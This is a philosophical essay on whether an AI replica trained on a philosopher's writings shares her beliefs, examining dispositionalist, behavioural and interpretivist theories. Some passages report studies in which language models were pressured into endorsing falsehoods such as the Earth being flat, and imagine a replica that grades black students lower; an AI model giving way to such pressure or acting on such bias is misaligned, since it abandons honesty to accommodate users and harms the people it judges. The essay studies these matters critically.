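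If the replica has no experience, it lacks every phenomenal disposition in the profile. We excused Joe because he goes on thinking about his beer while he lies about it, but a replica without experience would lack these dispositions in all circumstances. It would be at best what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between believer, which has one important part of the profile and lacks another. If it also changed its answer every time somebody reworded the question, it would lose much of the behavioural part as well. If the replica does have experiences of the right sort, nothing in his theory prevents it from fully believing. He says that scientists and the public strongly favour the view that AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious, but he expects that agreement to break down, perhaps soon, and the dispute that follows to last a long time.

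A behavioural dispositionalist ignores the last two rows of the table. She can excuse the replica for not blaming a friend because it is physically incapable of having one, and she can treat its lack of memory as we treat a forgetful person's. That leaves what the replica says and infers. If this stays consistent under rewording, she will say that the replica believes free will is compatible with determinism. This assumes that dispositions to speak can be enough for belief when no other dispositions are available, which not every behavioural dispositionalist accepts.

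Incapacity is also a weaker excuse for the replica than for a person. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures with beliefs and desires about the weather who are by nature unable to act on them. Schwitzgebel counts them as believers because they have the phenomenal and cognitive dispositions, and their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour. If the replica has no experience, it lacks the phenomenal dispositions too, so it has far fewer of the relevant dispositions left once we excuse its incapacities.

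### Narrow and wide dispositionalism

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use "narrow dispositionalism" for views that count no phenomenal dispositions and "wide dispositionalism" for views that count them. Many narrow dispositionalists define belief and desire together. Robert Stalnaker, for example, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. On this definition, a replica must not only produce the right sentences but also have desires that its actions serve, and it is far from obvious what those desires would be for a program that only answers questions.

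This may be why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make their case for language agents. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that lets it observe, remember and plan. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. Each inhabitant begins with a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals. The program adds the inhabitant's observations to a "memory stream" of English sentences, picks out the important ones, and has the model write a plan for the next day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its planning.

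According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a language agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence to that effect, because the sentence gives the agent the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions. They conclude that every viable form of narrow dispositionalism implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. On wide dispositionalism, agents without experience would be borderline believers at most. Their conclusion about agents doesn't automatically extend to a bare model, which, they say, can't form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself. Ruth's replica is closer to a bare model. If the company gave it a memory and let it send emails, the fifth row of the table would change to "present". The third row might change too if the replica began writing reproachful messages to colleagues who broke their promises.

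Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that phenomenal dispositions belong in the profile. They know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that including them explains more than a narrow dispositionalism that covers inferences as well as behaviour. They think that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

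Schwitzgebel's more recent paper partly answers this. It describes someone who always says that plaid dungarees are hideous and refuses to wear them, but who at the sight of them feels inner delight, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. I think this is right, but it shows only that having the wrong experiences counts against a belief, not that having none does. A replica without experience has no inner delight to contradict its words. The case for calling such a replica an in-between believer therefore depends mainly on the pragmatic claim that we want to know about a believer's inner life as well as what she will do.

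### Belief without the experience

People will want to talk about what AI systems "think" long before anyone settles whether they are conscious. For this purpose Schwitzgebel introduces belief*, a state defined like belief but without any requirement of consciousness. He gives conditions for a language model, which can be paraphrased as follows. A model believes* that p if:

1. it consistently says that p, in some form of words, when someone asks directly;
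2. it frequently says so when p bears on something else it is writing about;
3. it rarely denies p or professes ignorance of it, and rarely denies what plainly follows from it;
4. when p and its other beliefs* plainly imply q, and q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly says q or becomes readier to say it later;
5. all of this is fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against p.

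Fine-tuning on Ruth's articles should easily satisfy the first condition for her belief about free will. To test the second, a user could ask the replica about a judge who let a thief off because of his terrible childhood, without mentioning free will, and see whether Ruth's view shapes the answer. The third is less certain than it looks, because Ruth's articles set out her opponents' case at length before answering it, so the training text contains many fluent sentences denying what she believes. The user could test the fourth with the inference about blame, and the fifth with a student who raises a bad objection.

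If the replica passes, it believes* that free will is compatible with determinism. So does Ruth, because she meets all the requirements for belief, and belief* has only some of them. As long as the dispositions match, the argument from matched dispositions therefore works for belief* even if replicas have no experience. Schwitzgebel expects people to find the asterisk tiresome and drop it, until "believe" means what "believe*" means now. If that happens, it will be true to say that replicas share their originals' beliefs, because the meaning of "believe" will have changed.

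### How stable models' answers are

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet his conditions for belief. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said that waffles are better than eggs and sometimes said the opposite. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then reached the correct answer, cobalt, in the same reply. He thought that models did much better on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Developers have since replaced both models, and there is newer evidence on how models respond to rewording and pressure.

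Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers to differently worded questions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they put 16 questions to the model. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision that depended on it. They then inferred a hidden number z between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

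log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log(z / (1 − z)),

where α_j and β_j are constants fitted to that question and β_j is positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers depended on the wording and little else, no value of z would predict them well.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder also posed the same choice in different ways. A bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not is worth taking when 2z > 1 − z, that is, when z is above one third. They compared this with telling the model to act whenever the probability exceeds one third, and with telling it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability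 before they would bet. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined closely.

This is good evidence that strong models can meet something like the first, second and fourth conditions, at least for judgements of probability. It doesn't cover philosophical opinions, or models fine-tuned to answer as one person. Other studies have conflicting results on whether larger models are more consistent. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models passed consistency checks more often, while *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that size alone brings no improvement, though further training on code and mathematics does.

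For the fifth condition, pressure matters more than rewording. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a program trained on text can't really know anything, but gave no evidence against the facts. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Their eight successors, tested in February 2026, often resisted the appeals to friendship. In an early supplement, Sokol and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 held out on all five facts, but in the later version of the paper they report that every model eventually gave way. Typically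 a model first conceded that its confidence was only a product of its training, then treated this as a reason to doubt the fact itself.

Schwitzgebel mentions this work as a caution about even the best-known facts. The test is demanding, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any one of the five. They didn't put people through the same conversations, and they note that a model may be accommodating the user. As with Joe, how serious the lapse is depends on how far it spreads. A model that says the Earth is flat after twenty turns of badgering, but gives the right answer in every fresh conversation, deviates only in a narrow range of circumstances, so it seems fair to say it still believes* the Earth is round. Ruth's replica may be easier to move, because there are respectable arguments against her view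 of free will.

### Questions the original never considered

Suppose a student asks the replica whether someone keeps a promise freely if he keeps it only because a hypnotist told him to. Ruth has never thought about the question. The replica says no and gives a reason Ruth would like. Does the replica share her belief?

The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished between having a belief that one isn't thinking of and merely being disposed to form a belief. Even while asleep, Ruth believes that free will is compatible with determinism, but she has at most a disposition to form a belief about the hypnotist if somebody raises the question. If Audi is right, she has no belief about the hypnotist for the replica to share, and the replica has matched only her disposition to reach a certain conclusion.

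Schwitzgebel would draw the line less sharply. He believes that there are eight planets, and presumably also that there are fewer than nine. It is less clear that he already believed that there are fewer than 127, or that Shakespeare probably put the number too low. A theory on which beliefs are stored sentences seems to need a definite boundary between the ones in storage and the ones we quickly work out. On his theory, a description of someone's beliefs gradually fits less well the further it gets from what the person would spontaneously say and, on reflection, agree to. A description of Ruth's view of the hypnotist would fit her poorly, because she doesn't take any view of him for granted and wouldn't be surprised to hear a colleague disagree.

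There may be no definite answer that she would give. If she first thinks of the promise-keeper's lack of control, she may say that he isn't free. If she first remembers that he would have kept the promise anyway, she may say that he is. Models can vary in a similar way. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write out several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had written. Stronger models might vary less. If a replica's answer depends on its line of reasoning in this way, the belief it expresses looks more like one formed on the spot than one the replica had all along.

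A single reply doesn't show whether the person already held the belief or would only have formed it when asked, since the replica answers the question about the hypnotist as fluently as the one about determinism. The difference matters most when people want to use replicas to decide for someone. A patient who often told her family that she would refuse a feeding tube had a belief about what she wanted, and a good replica might match it. If she never considered the question, the replica can at best reach a conclusion she might have reached, and there might be more than one.

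## Whether dispositions to speak are enough

Ruth's replica can only produce words, so the argument that it shares her beliefs needs premise 3b, that anything with all the verbal dispositions in the profile for p has enough of the profile to believe that p. Few philosophers have accepted a claim this strong. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) names Rudolf Carnap, Wilfrid Sellars and Ronald de Sousa as tempted by the view that believing something is just being disposed to avow it. He leaves open whether any of them fully accepted it.

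The American philosopher W. V. Quine built his account of meaning on people's dispositions to assent to or dissent from sentences, but he didn't reduce belief to them. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist working on a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist later tries the word out as a question and notes when people assent and when they dissent. In *The Web of Belief* (1970), Quine and J. S. Ullian wrote that someone who believes Hannibal crossed the Alps is disposed, among other things, to say yes when asked. Someone who believes that frozen food thaws on the table is disposed, among other things, to leave it there only when she wants it thawed. The two examples suggest that how much of a belief shows in what a person says depends on what the belief is about.

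In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing liked that typing separated intellectual abilities from bodily ones. Schwitzgebel suggests that a behaviourist who thinks linguistic dispositions are enough for belief might count a language model as a believer if it passed a rigorous enough test of this kind. An old friend of Ruth's could judge her replica by exchanging typed messages with both of them. If the friend couldn't tell them apart, that would be some evidence that they match in words, but it wouldn't show whether matching in words is enough for the replica to share Ruth's beliefs.

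### Acting as if something were so

The opposing tradition ties belief to action. David Hume had identified belief with the vividness of an idea in the mind, but in 1859 the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain wrote that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". *Belief as a Disposition to Act* (Engel, 2005) describes how C. S. Peirce adopted this view and made it a foundation of pragmatism. For Peirce, to believe a proposition is to have a habit of acting in ways that will get us what we want only if the proposition is true.

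Peirce thought a habit was a belief only if it guided what we do in imagination as well as in fact. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first may not think of the left leg when he imagines getting dressed, so that habit is not a belief. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines a fire bursting out beside him, he will also imagine jumping back. Engel adds that the "effects" by which Peirce identified a belief were mainly other thoughts and beliefs, so even this tradition gives inference a large role.

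In the 1930s the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite analysed believing a proposition as having it in mind and being disposed to act as if it were true. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus dropped the requirement of having it in mind. In *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1990) she holds, roughly, that someone believes something if, given her needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were so. Marcus objected to language-centred accounts, which treat believing as a relation to a sentence and sincere assent as enough to show it. On her view, saying something is one action among others and has to be weighed with them.

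*The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies Marcus's proposals to psychiatry. It argues that we should ask whether a patient genuinely believes what she says, and that it is unhelpful to ask whether delusions are beliefs. If a patient insists that the nurses are poisoning her food but eats all of it every day without hesitation, her eating counts against her having the belief, even though her words count towards it.

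If Marcus is right, premise 3b is false as a general claim about belief. But she doesn't dismiss speech altogether, so a replica's words would still be relevant to whether it shares the person's beliefs.

### Creatures without words

Marcus imagines a man and his dog, both desperately thirsty in a desert, who hurry towards the same mirage. Both seem to believe there is water ahead, though only the man could say so. Similarly, an infant who crawls to the cushion where someone has hidden a toy seems to believe the toy is there, without being able to say so.

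Davidson denied that a creature without language can have beliefs. One of his reasons was that we can't say precisely what a dog believes. If a dog chases a cat to an oak, which is also the oldest tree in the garden, and barks up at the branches, does it believe that the cat went up the oak or up the oldest tree? The question has no good answer, but that may only mean that dogs' beliefs are less fine-grained than ours. Even if Davidson is right that belief requires language, it doesn't follow that having language is enough for belief.

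If dogs do have beliefs, then dispositions to speak are not necessary for belief, but they might still be sufficient. A defender of premise 3b can say that any large enough part of the dispositional profile will do, as long as nothing contradicts it. On this view, a dog's dispositions to act could be enough for belief, and so could the replica's dispositions to speak.

### Juliet and the glass walkway

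Schwitzgebel's best-known example against this defence is Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely and well that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks round the room on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A good essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it. Her bias affects her marking, and on a hiring committee she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is able. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

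Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes. Aaron Zimmerman says that she believes in equality and that her other reactions come from something less than belief. David Hunter says that she believes the races are unequal and wishes she didn't. Brie Gertler suggests that she believes both. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that she switches from one to the other, though it is then hard to say what she believes while doing something unrelated to race, such as mowing the lawn. Schwitzgebel counts this as a case of in-between belief.

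The philosopher Tamar Gendler holds that Juliet believes in equality but also has what Gendler calls an alief, a habitual and automatic tendency to respond in a certain way. Gendler also counts as an alief the fear of someone who trembles on a high glass walkway while being quite sure that the glass will hold. She argues that beliefs, by their nature, change in response to evidence, as Juliet's considered opinion does and her gut reactions don't. Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference. When he learned that "LOL" stands for "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his automatic responses changed too. And Juliet's considered opinion may owe something to her liberal politics as well as to the evidence.

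Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler about the walkway, however. The visitor's contrary reactions are limited to things like trembling, while Juliet's include conclusions, for example about why a student failed. The visitor's actions, as well as her words, are evidence that she believes the glass is solid. She bought a ticket, walked out over the drop and let her children follow. If she said that the glass was solid but refused to step on it, she would be like Ryle's second skater, and we would doubt that she meant it.

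Juliet and the skater are not counterexamples to premise 3b if we limit it to things that, like the replica, only produce words. Juliet's sincere words are not enough for belief because so much else about her contradicts them, but the replica has no gut reactions to contradict what it says.

But a replica could still be like Juliet. Suppose a company trains one on her articles and on years of her marks, comments and references. It argues that the races are equally intelligent when asked, but gives the black students lower marks when it grades essays with the students' names on them. Both the arguments and the marks are text, so a replica can say that p whenever anyone asks and still lack many of the verbal dispositions in the profile for p, including some that show only when nobody has mentioned p.

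If the company trains the replica only on Juliet's articles, the replica may be a more consistent egalitarian than she is. Then it won't match her, and it can't share a belief that she only half has. The second premise of the original argument fails for Juliet because she doesn't have the full profile herself. A developer who works only from what people publish will tend to copy the beliefs they profess, and will miss the places where they don't live up to them.

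### The woman who can only blink

Suppose a stroke leaves Ruth able to move only one eyelid. She blinks to choose letters on a screen, where her visitors read her sentences. Nobody would conclude that she no longer believes that free will is compatible with determinism, or that her pills are in the left-hand drawer. Yet text is the only evidence her visitors have. If they are right to call her a believer, it seems unfair not to call a replica one when it would send them exactly the same text. This is the strongest case for premise 3b.

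An opponent will reply that Ruth still has her other dispositions, though they are blocked, while the replica lacks them. A wine glass packed in foam won't break if somebody drops the box, but it is still fragile, because it would break if dropped without the foam. Likewise, if a surgeon could repair the damage, Ruth would reach for the left-hand drawer at pill time. No repair would make the replica do this, because it has no blocked disposition to restore.

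This reply has two difficulties. The first is that the replica might also count as blocked. If asked what it would do on thin ice, it may well answer that it would go back slowly the way it came. Engineers could connect it to a robot and write a program that turns such sentences into movements. The robot would then walk off the ice, and we might say that the lack of such a program had been blocking the replica. The opponent can answer that the surgeon gives Ruth back something she had, while the engineers give the replica something new.

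That answer fails for a woman who has been paralysed since birth. She never learned to reach for anything, and if a surgeon connected her nerves, she would still have to learn, as an infant does. So she has no fully formed disposition to reach that the paralysis is blocking. But she surely believes that her pills are in the left-hand drawer if her nurse always takes them from there, so blocked dispositions to move can't be what makes her a believer.

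The paralysed woman has more than her words, though. She is alarmed when a new nurse opens the wrong drawer and relieved when he tries the other. She works out silently that the pills are within a visiting child's reach, and tomorrow she will remember worrying about it. She may imagine reaching for them herself, which Peirce would count in favour of her having the belief. Her visitors can reasonably treat her text as a sign of all this because they know what kind of creature she is. They can't assume the same of the replica. Her case shows that a believer need not be able to move, but not that words alone are enough.

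A dispositionalist who ignores experience can distinguish the woman from the replica only by her inferences, memories and plans, not by her alarm and relief. A replica with a good memory might have something like these inferences, memories and plans too, so the behavioural dispositionalist has to treat the two as much more alike in what they believe than most people would.

### Strawson's Weather Watchers

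Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes a case more extreme than paralysis. Its Weather Watchers think and feel, but they are fixed to the ground and lack even dispositions to behave. If one of them believes that it is about to rain, it is not disposed to say so or to act on the belief.

The Watchers weaken the reply about blocked dispositions, because nothing is blocked in their case. Anyone who accepts that the Watchers have beliefs can't deny that the replica has them just because it lacks nonverbal dispositions. To deny it, they need another reason, such as a lack of experience.

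A philosopher who counts only outward behaviour has to deny that the Watchers have beliefs. She can ask what makes a Watcher's state a belief that it will rain rather than a hope. With people, we would look at whether they take an umbrella. A defender of Strawson can answer that a Watcher who believed it would rain would be surprised when the sky cleared, while one who only hoped for rain would be disappointed. That seems a fair answer, but it relies entirely on feelings and expectations. A behavioural theory can't use the feelings, and a replica may not have any.

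### Hannibal and the left-hand drawer

In his 2008 paper, Schwitzgebel offers a rough rule for when a missing disposition is excusable. An excuse goes too far if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. Saying that the paralysed woman believes her pills are in the left-hand drawer is still very useful to her nurse, because he can predict what will alarm her and where she will send somebody to look. If we excuse a replica for lacking every disposition except verbal ones, then attributing a belief to it lets us predict only what it will write, which is a greater loss for some beliefs than for others.

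If we consider only dispositions to speak, we lose very little of the belief that Hannibal crossed the Alps. Someone who believes it says so when asked, objects to a book in which he reaches Italy by sea, and infers that his army must have been cold. She might also stop to look at a plaque on a mountain pass, but most people who believe it never do anything about Hannibal except talk and think. Believing that the ice is thin, by contrast, consists mostly of dispositions to act and feel.

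Philosophical beliefs are harder to place. Schwitzgebel describes Kaipeng, who is convinced by Stoic arguments that death is not bad. He can recite the arguments and accepts each step, yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only at the thought of pain. The claim is as abstract as Ruth's, but much of what would show that he believes it is not speech. Ruth's belief about free will lies between Kaipeng's case and the belief about Hannibal. It involves many dispositions to argue and draw conclusions, but also some to blame and forgive people.

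A more modest premise would cover only the beliefs that words can carry:

If the dispositional profile for believing that p consists almost entirely of dispositions to say things and draw inferences, then anything with all the verbal dispositions in that profile has enough of the profile to believe that p.

Under 3c, a replica could share Ruth's belief about Hannibal but not her belief about the pills, and it might have most of the dispositions required for her belief about free will. A behavioural dispositionalist would find this result reasonable, and it fits the way Quine and Ullian chose their examples. A phenomenal dispositionalist will object that even the belief about Hannibal involves dispositions to assent inwardly and to feel surprise.

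Peirce wrote in 1898 that full belief is willingness to act on a proposition "in vital crises", and that it has no place in pure science. Scientists, in his account, merely add the propositions they accept to a list of premises for future use. On this view, Ruth's attitude to claims about Hannibal may not be full belief either. That doesn't weaken the argument for sharing, because she and the replica could still share whatever lesser attitude she has.

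A more serious objection is that beliefs don't come one at a time. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares a person, Bob, with a question-answering program, BOT. When asked which country lies south of Rwanda, both answer Burundi. Bob can check this on a map, ask somebody who knows or argue about it with a friend. BOT produces words likely to follow the question and can't check whether they are true. Shanahan argues that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. An encyclopedia contains the fact about Burundi but doesn't believe it. If this is right, a replica can't have the belief about Hannibal while lacking all beliefs of the other sort.

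A defender of 3c can point out that Ruth can't go and look at Hannibal either. She has only read about him or heard about him from people who had read about him. Looking around also won't settle whether free will is compatible with determinism. Shanahan concedes that reasoning is a harder case than belief, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. For example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever these words mean.

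This defence works only in part. Ruth has seen mountains and knows what cold is like, which gives her some understanding of what she believes about Hannibal. She would also change her mind if historians discovered that he had gone by sea. A replica that can't take in new evidence would keep saying that he crossed the Alps. So 3c is plausible only for replicas that revise their answers when they get new evidence, even if it reaches them as text.

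### What tools and robots add

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he never meant to say that language models are "just" predictors of the next word and so can't have beliefs. He asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without caveats, and answers with a series of increasingly capable systems, each of which the word fits better than the last. The bare model does nothing until somebody builds it into something larger. A chatbot at least behaves, and we can speak loosely of what it thinks. Next come models that take in images, then models that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally models that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world.

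Shanahan illustrates what the chatbot lacks with the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can go and look inside, then report back, but a chatbot can't. He thinks the word "belief" was originally used in situations like this, where people change what they say and do after finding something out.

But after her stroke, Ruth can't walk over to the pot. She can ask her daughter to look, and she will believe the answer. So the requirement has to be that a believer can find things out somehow, and a replica could do that with a camera or by asking its users. Shanahan's views seem to have moved in this direction. In a passage added to the 2024 version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, he accepts that consulting outside sources gives a system some access to a reality against which its words can be measured. He adds that "belief" is then a little less misleading,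 because such a system might seek evidence and change its mind.

Developers now routinely connect models to programs that search the web, send email and make purchases. Suppose Ruth thinks the trains from her town are unreliable, so she always takes one an hour earlier than she needs to. A replica that can only chat will say that the trains are unreliable. If the company gives it her calendar, her bank card and access to a booking site, it can also book the eight o'clock train when the nine o'clock would get her there on time. It would then have one of the practical dispositions in the profile.

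If this replica says that the trains are unreliable but always books the last one that could possibly arrive on time, it is like the skater who praises the ice and stays at the edge. The version of premise 3b limited to things that only produce words can't excuse the mismatch, because this replica also books trains. Such conflicts are fairly likely, because a replica trained on Ruth's letters has learned how she talks about trains but not how she books them. Unless her records include old tickets, its booking habits will come from the general model.

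A language model produces a string of tokens both when it replies to someone and when it books a train ticket. The surrounding program then displays the reply or sends the booking to the railway company. If any disposition to produce words is verbal, then both of these are, but so is everything else a language model could ever do, including driving a robot, and the distinction between verbal and non-verbal dispositions stops being useful.

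People also act by speaking. A general can start a battle by saying "Fire", and Ruth, after her stroke, moves her pills by asking her daughter to move them. It is therefore more helpful to look at what words are used for than at the fact that they are words. "The trains are unreliable" is an assertion, which is false if the trains are punctual, whereas a booking can't be true or false. If the trains are punctual, the booking leaves Ruth waiting for an hour on a cold platform. When the replica types the booking command, it is acting as if the trains were unreliable, which is what Marcus and Braithwaite ask for, even though it can only act by typing.

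Marcus's account also depends on the believer's needs, so it has the same problem as Stalnaker's definition. Ruth, not the replica, would spend the hour on the platform. The replica may have a goal of its own, such as getting her there on time, or it may only be continuing a text in which somebody has that goal.

Connecting a language model to a robot adds some of the dispositions to act that belief involves. In SayCan, a 2022 system that Shanahan discusses, a person tells a robot to clear up a spill, and a language model scores possible next steps, such as finding a sponge, for how useful they would be. A separate program uses the robot's sensors to estimate which steps are possible at that moment, and the robot attempts the step that best combines usefulness and feasibility. Shanahan thought an engineer should hesitate to say that the system really understood the situation, because the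 robot had only a few simple actions and very little use for language.

Schwitzgebel imagines a more capable robot that fetches pills for patients. Somebody moves the pills while it is out of the room, and at pill time it goes to the drawer where it left them, finds nothing, asks whether anyone has moved them and starts to search. He thinks it would be natural to say that the robot believed the pills were in that drawer, and that such a robot, if it also used language well enough, would meet reasonable behavioural criteria for belief*. This is the kind of belief that Ruth's text-only replica most clearly lacked.

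Suppose the company puts Ruth's replica into such a robot. On a behavioural theory, it now plausibly has beliefs about drawers, pots and thin ice. But it gets these beliefs by looking at its own surroundings. If the robot is in a care home in another town, where the pills are in the right-hand drawer, it will believe that they are on the right, while Ruth still believes that hers are on the left. It can share her general opinions, such as the one about free will, wherever it is. To share her beliefs about her own house, it would have to live there and notice what she notices. Even then, they would disagree when it looked into a pot she hadn't checked.

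## Belief as what the best interpretation attributes

A dispositionalist can examine a replica one belief at a time, by listing the dispositions that go with the belief and checking which of them the replica has. An interpretivist considers everything the replica does and looks for the beliefs and desires that would together make the most sense of it. If one of those beliefs is that free will is compatible with determinism, the replica believes it. On this view a replica can have beliefs without a body or conscious experience, but the interpreter has to identify its desires too, which is harder than identifying its beliefs.

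### How an interpreter works

Dennett set out the intentional stance as a procedure in "True Believers" (1981). To predict what someone will do, we work out which beliefs she ought to have, given her place in the world and her purpose, then which desires she ought to have, and expect her to act on those beliefs and desires.

Suppose a journal asks Ruth to review a manuscript whose author claims that brain scans have disproved free will. An interpreter assumes that she wants the journal to publish good work, and that she will read the manuscript carefully and notice that the author never defines "free". So the interpreter predicts that she will ask the author to define his terms and to explain why a free choice can't have causes in the brain. If she recommends publication without comment, the interpreter has to revise this interpretation of her. Perhaps Ruth was ill and only skimmed the manuscript,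 or perhaps she has changed her mind about free will. Her next lecture will help decide between these explanations.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson describes an interpreter who has to work out a stranger's unknown language. The interpreter can't tell what the stranger believes from his words without knowing what they mean, and can't learn what they mean without some idea of what he believes. Davidson's interpreter therefore starts by noting which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. For instance, a speaker named Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, when it is raining near him. Many such observations of Kurt and his neighbours support the hypothesis that "Es regnet" is true when it is raining near the speaker.

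This works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should assume that he is, and choose the interpretation that makes a speaker's beliefs mostly true and consistent by her own standards. Davidson thought charity was necessary because if her translation made Kurt wrong about nearly everything, she would have no reason to trust it. Kurt can still make mistakes, but she can identify them only against a background of agreement.

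Nearly everything the replica says about its childhood, its daughter and its bad knees is false if its "I" refers to the program, and true if its "I" refers to Ruth. A charitable interpreter therefore has some reason to translate the replica's "I" as "Ruth". On that translation, when the replica says "I was born in Boston", it believes, as Ruth does, that Ruth was born in Boston. But the same translation makes the replica's answer false when a user asks who is typing and it says "I am", because Ruth isn't typing.

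An interpreter also has to settle beliefs and desires together. Suppose Ruth takes an umbrella. Let p be how likely she thinks rain is, L how much she would mind getting wet, and c how much she minds carrying the umbrella. If she is rational, her choice shows only that

p × L > c.

She may be nearly certain of rain, or she may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Her attitude to bets can show which is true. Suppose she would accept a bet that wins three pounds if it rains and loses one if it doesn't, but would refuse it if the prize were only two pounds. Let p be the probability she gives to rain. Assuming that each pound matters equally to her, 3p > 1 − p and 2p < 1 − p, so p lies between a quarter and a third. Since she took the umbrella, she must mind getting wet more than three times as much as she minds carrying it. Davidson later brought desire into his theory in roughly this way,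 by borrowing from decision theory.

### What a system would do

Nobody offered Ruth those bets. The interpreter used facts about what she *would* have done, and interpretivists generally count such facts as evidence. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, to explain a system's behaviour well, a hypothesis about its beliefs and desires must offer a sufficiently simpler explanation and predict accurately enough across a wide enough range of circumstances that could have arisen but didn't.

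When a loudspeaker plays a recording of one of Ruth's lectures, every word fits the hypothesis that the loudspeaker believes free will is compatible with determinism. But if a student interrupts with a question, the recording carries on. The replica would answer him, but fifty good answers from its past don't establish that it would, so an interpreter has to ask it new questions, just as a dispositionalist does.

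Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) gives a way of thinking about simplicity. A pattern in some data is real, he proposes, if there is a description of the data that is more efficient than listing them item by item. Suppose a replica has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A plain list of the answers takes 1,000 bits, one for each answer. If our interpretation of the replica predicts 95 per cent of them, we can replace the list with the interpretation and a record of the exceptions. By the standard formula of information theory, the exceptions take

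1,000 × (−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 286 bits.

So the interpretation is worth having if we can state it in fewer than about 714 bits, roughly a sentence of English. If it predicts only 60 per cent of the answers, the exceptions take about 971 bits, which leaves almost no room for the interpretation. A million questions would leave far more room, because the saving grows with the number of questions while the interpretation stays the same length. A replica can therefore contradict itself occasionally and still show a real pattern, provided the pattern covers enough questions.

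As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe his view, Dennett also requires that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact would. This excludes cases that are too easy. In Dennett's example, someone attributes to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. The attribution correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that it wouldn't.

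Pure interpretivism is the view that meeting these standards is enough for belief. Ruth's replica does well by them. A user who knows only that the replica is a program trained to continue text can't predict what it will say about the judge who let off a thief because of his terrible childhood, but a user who supposes it believes that people can be free and blameworthy in a deterministic world can predict this answer and many others. The user could predict these answers just as well by supposing that the program is predicting what Ruth would say, so that hypothesis is a serious rival. Dennett accepted that two different interpretations might fit the same person about equally well, with no deeper fact to decide which gives her real beliefs.

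### What the replica wants

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, for an interpretivist, a system can't have beliefs without desires or desires without beliefs. The same is true on Stalnaker's definition. On this view, a system with no goals would have no beliefs, however rich its inner representations. An interpretivist therefore can't avoid asking what ChatGPT wants, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman do in their interpretationist study *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

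Ruth's letters express many desires, including that her students understand her and that her daughter phone more often. The replica will tell a user that it wants both. When a student misunderstands an argument, the replica tries a simpler version, then an example, then a question to find out where he went wrong, so a desire to make him understand explains something it does. But it never tries to get the daughter to phone, though it could ask a user to pass on a message, so an interpreter has little reason to attribute that desire to it. The interpreter can still attribute beliefs about the daughter by supposing that the replica wants to answer questions truthfully. Supposing this would let her attribute a great many of Ruth's other beliefs to the replica too.

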